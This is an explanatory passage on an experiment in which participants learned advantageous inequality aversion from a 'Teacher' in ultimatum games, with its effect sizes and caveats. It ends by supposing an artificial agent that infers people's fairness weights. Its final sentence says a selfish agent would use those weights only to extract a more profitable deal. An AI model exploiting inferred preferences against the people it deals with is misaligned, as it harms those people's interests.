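Experimental evidence suggests that people can acquire a fairness motive from someone else. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*, Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2025) asked 200 Americans to respond to ultimatum offers to split a dollar. The participants then decided on behalf of another responder, called the Teacher, and saw after each decision what the Teacher would have preferred. One group's Teacher wanted to refuse only offers that gave the Teacher less than half, while the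 other group's Teacher also wanted to refuse offers of more than half.

Participants then responded for themselves again, to new proposers. Refusals of 70 cents rose 10 percentage points more in the second group than in the first, and refusals of 90 cents rose 15 points more. In a second experiment, participants never saw the Teacher's view of 90-cent offers, yet the difference for those offers was still 12 points. A model that inferred the Teacher's weights in the Fehr-Schmidt formula fitted participants' choices while learning better than models that learned a separate response to each offer.

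The participants had acquired a motive by the definition used here, since they gave up their own money in cases they had not been taught about. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the first group's Teacher accepted every generous offer and may have taught that group to accept more of them. The researchers also measured the change soon after the lessons, so it may not last.

An artificial agent could learn in the same two steps. It would first infer a person's weights, which would improve its predictions, and then use those weights in its own reward, which would give it a motive to act on them. The participants took the second step without being told to, but a selfish agent would use the inferred weights only to choose a more profitable offer.
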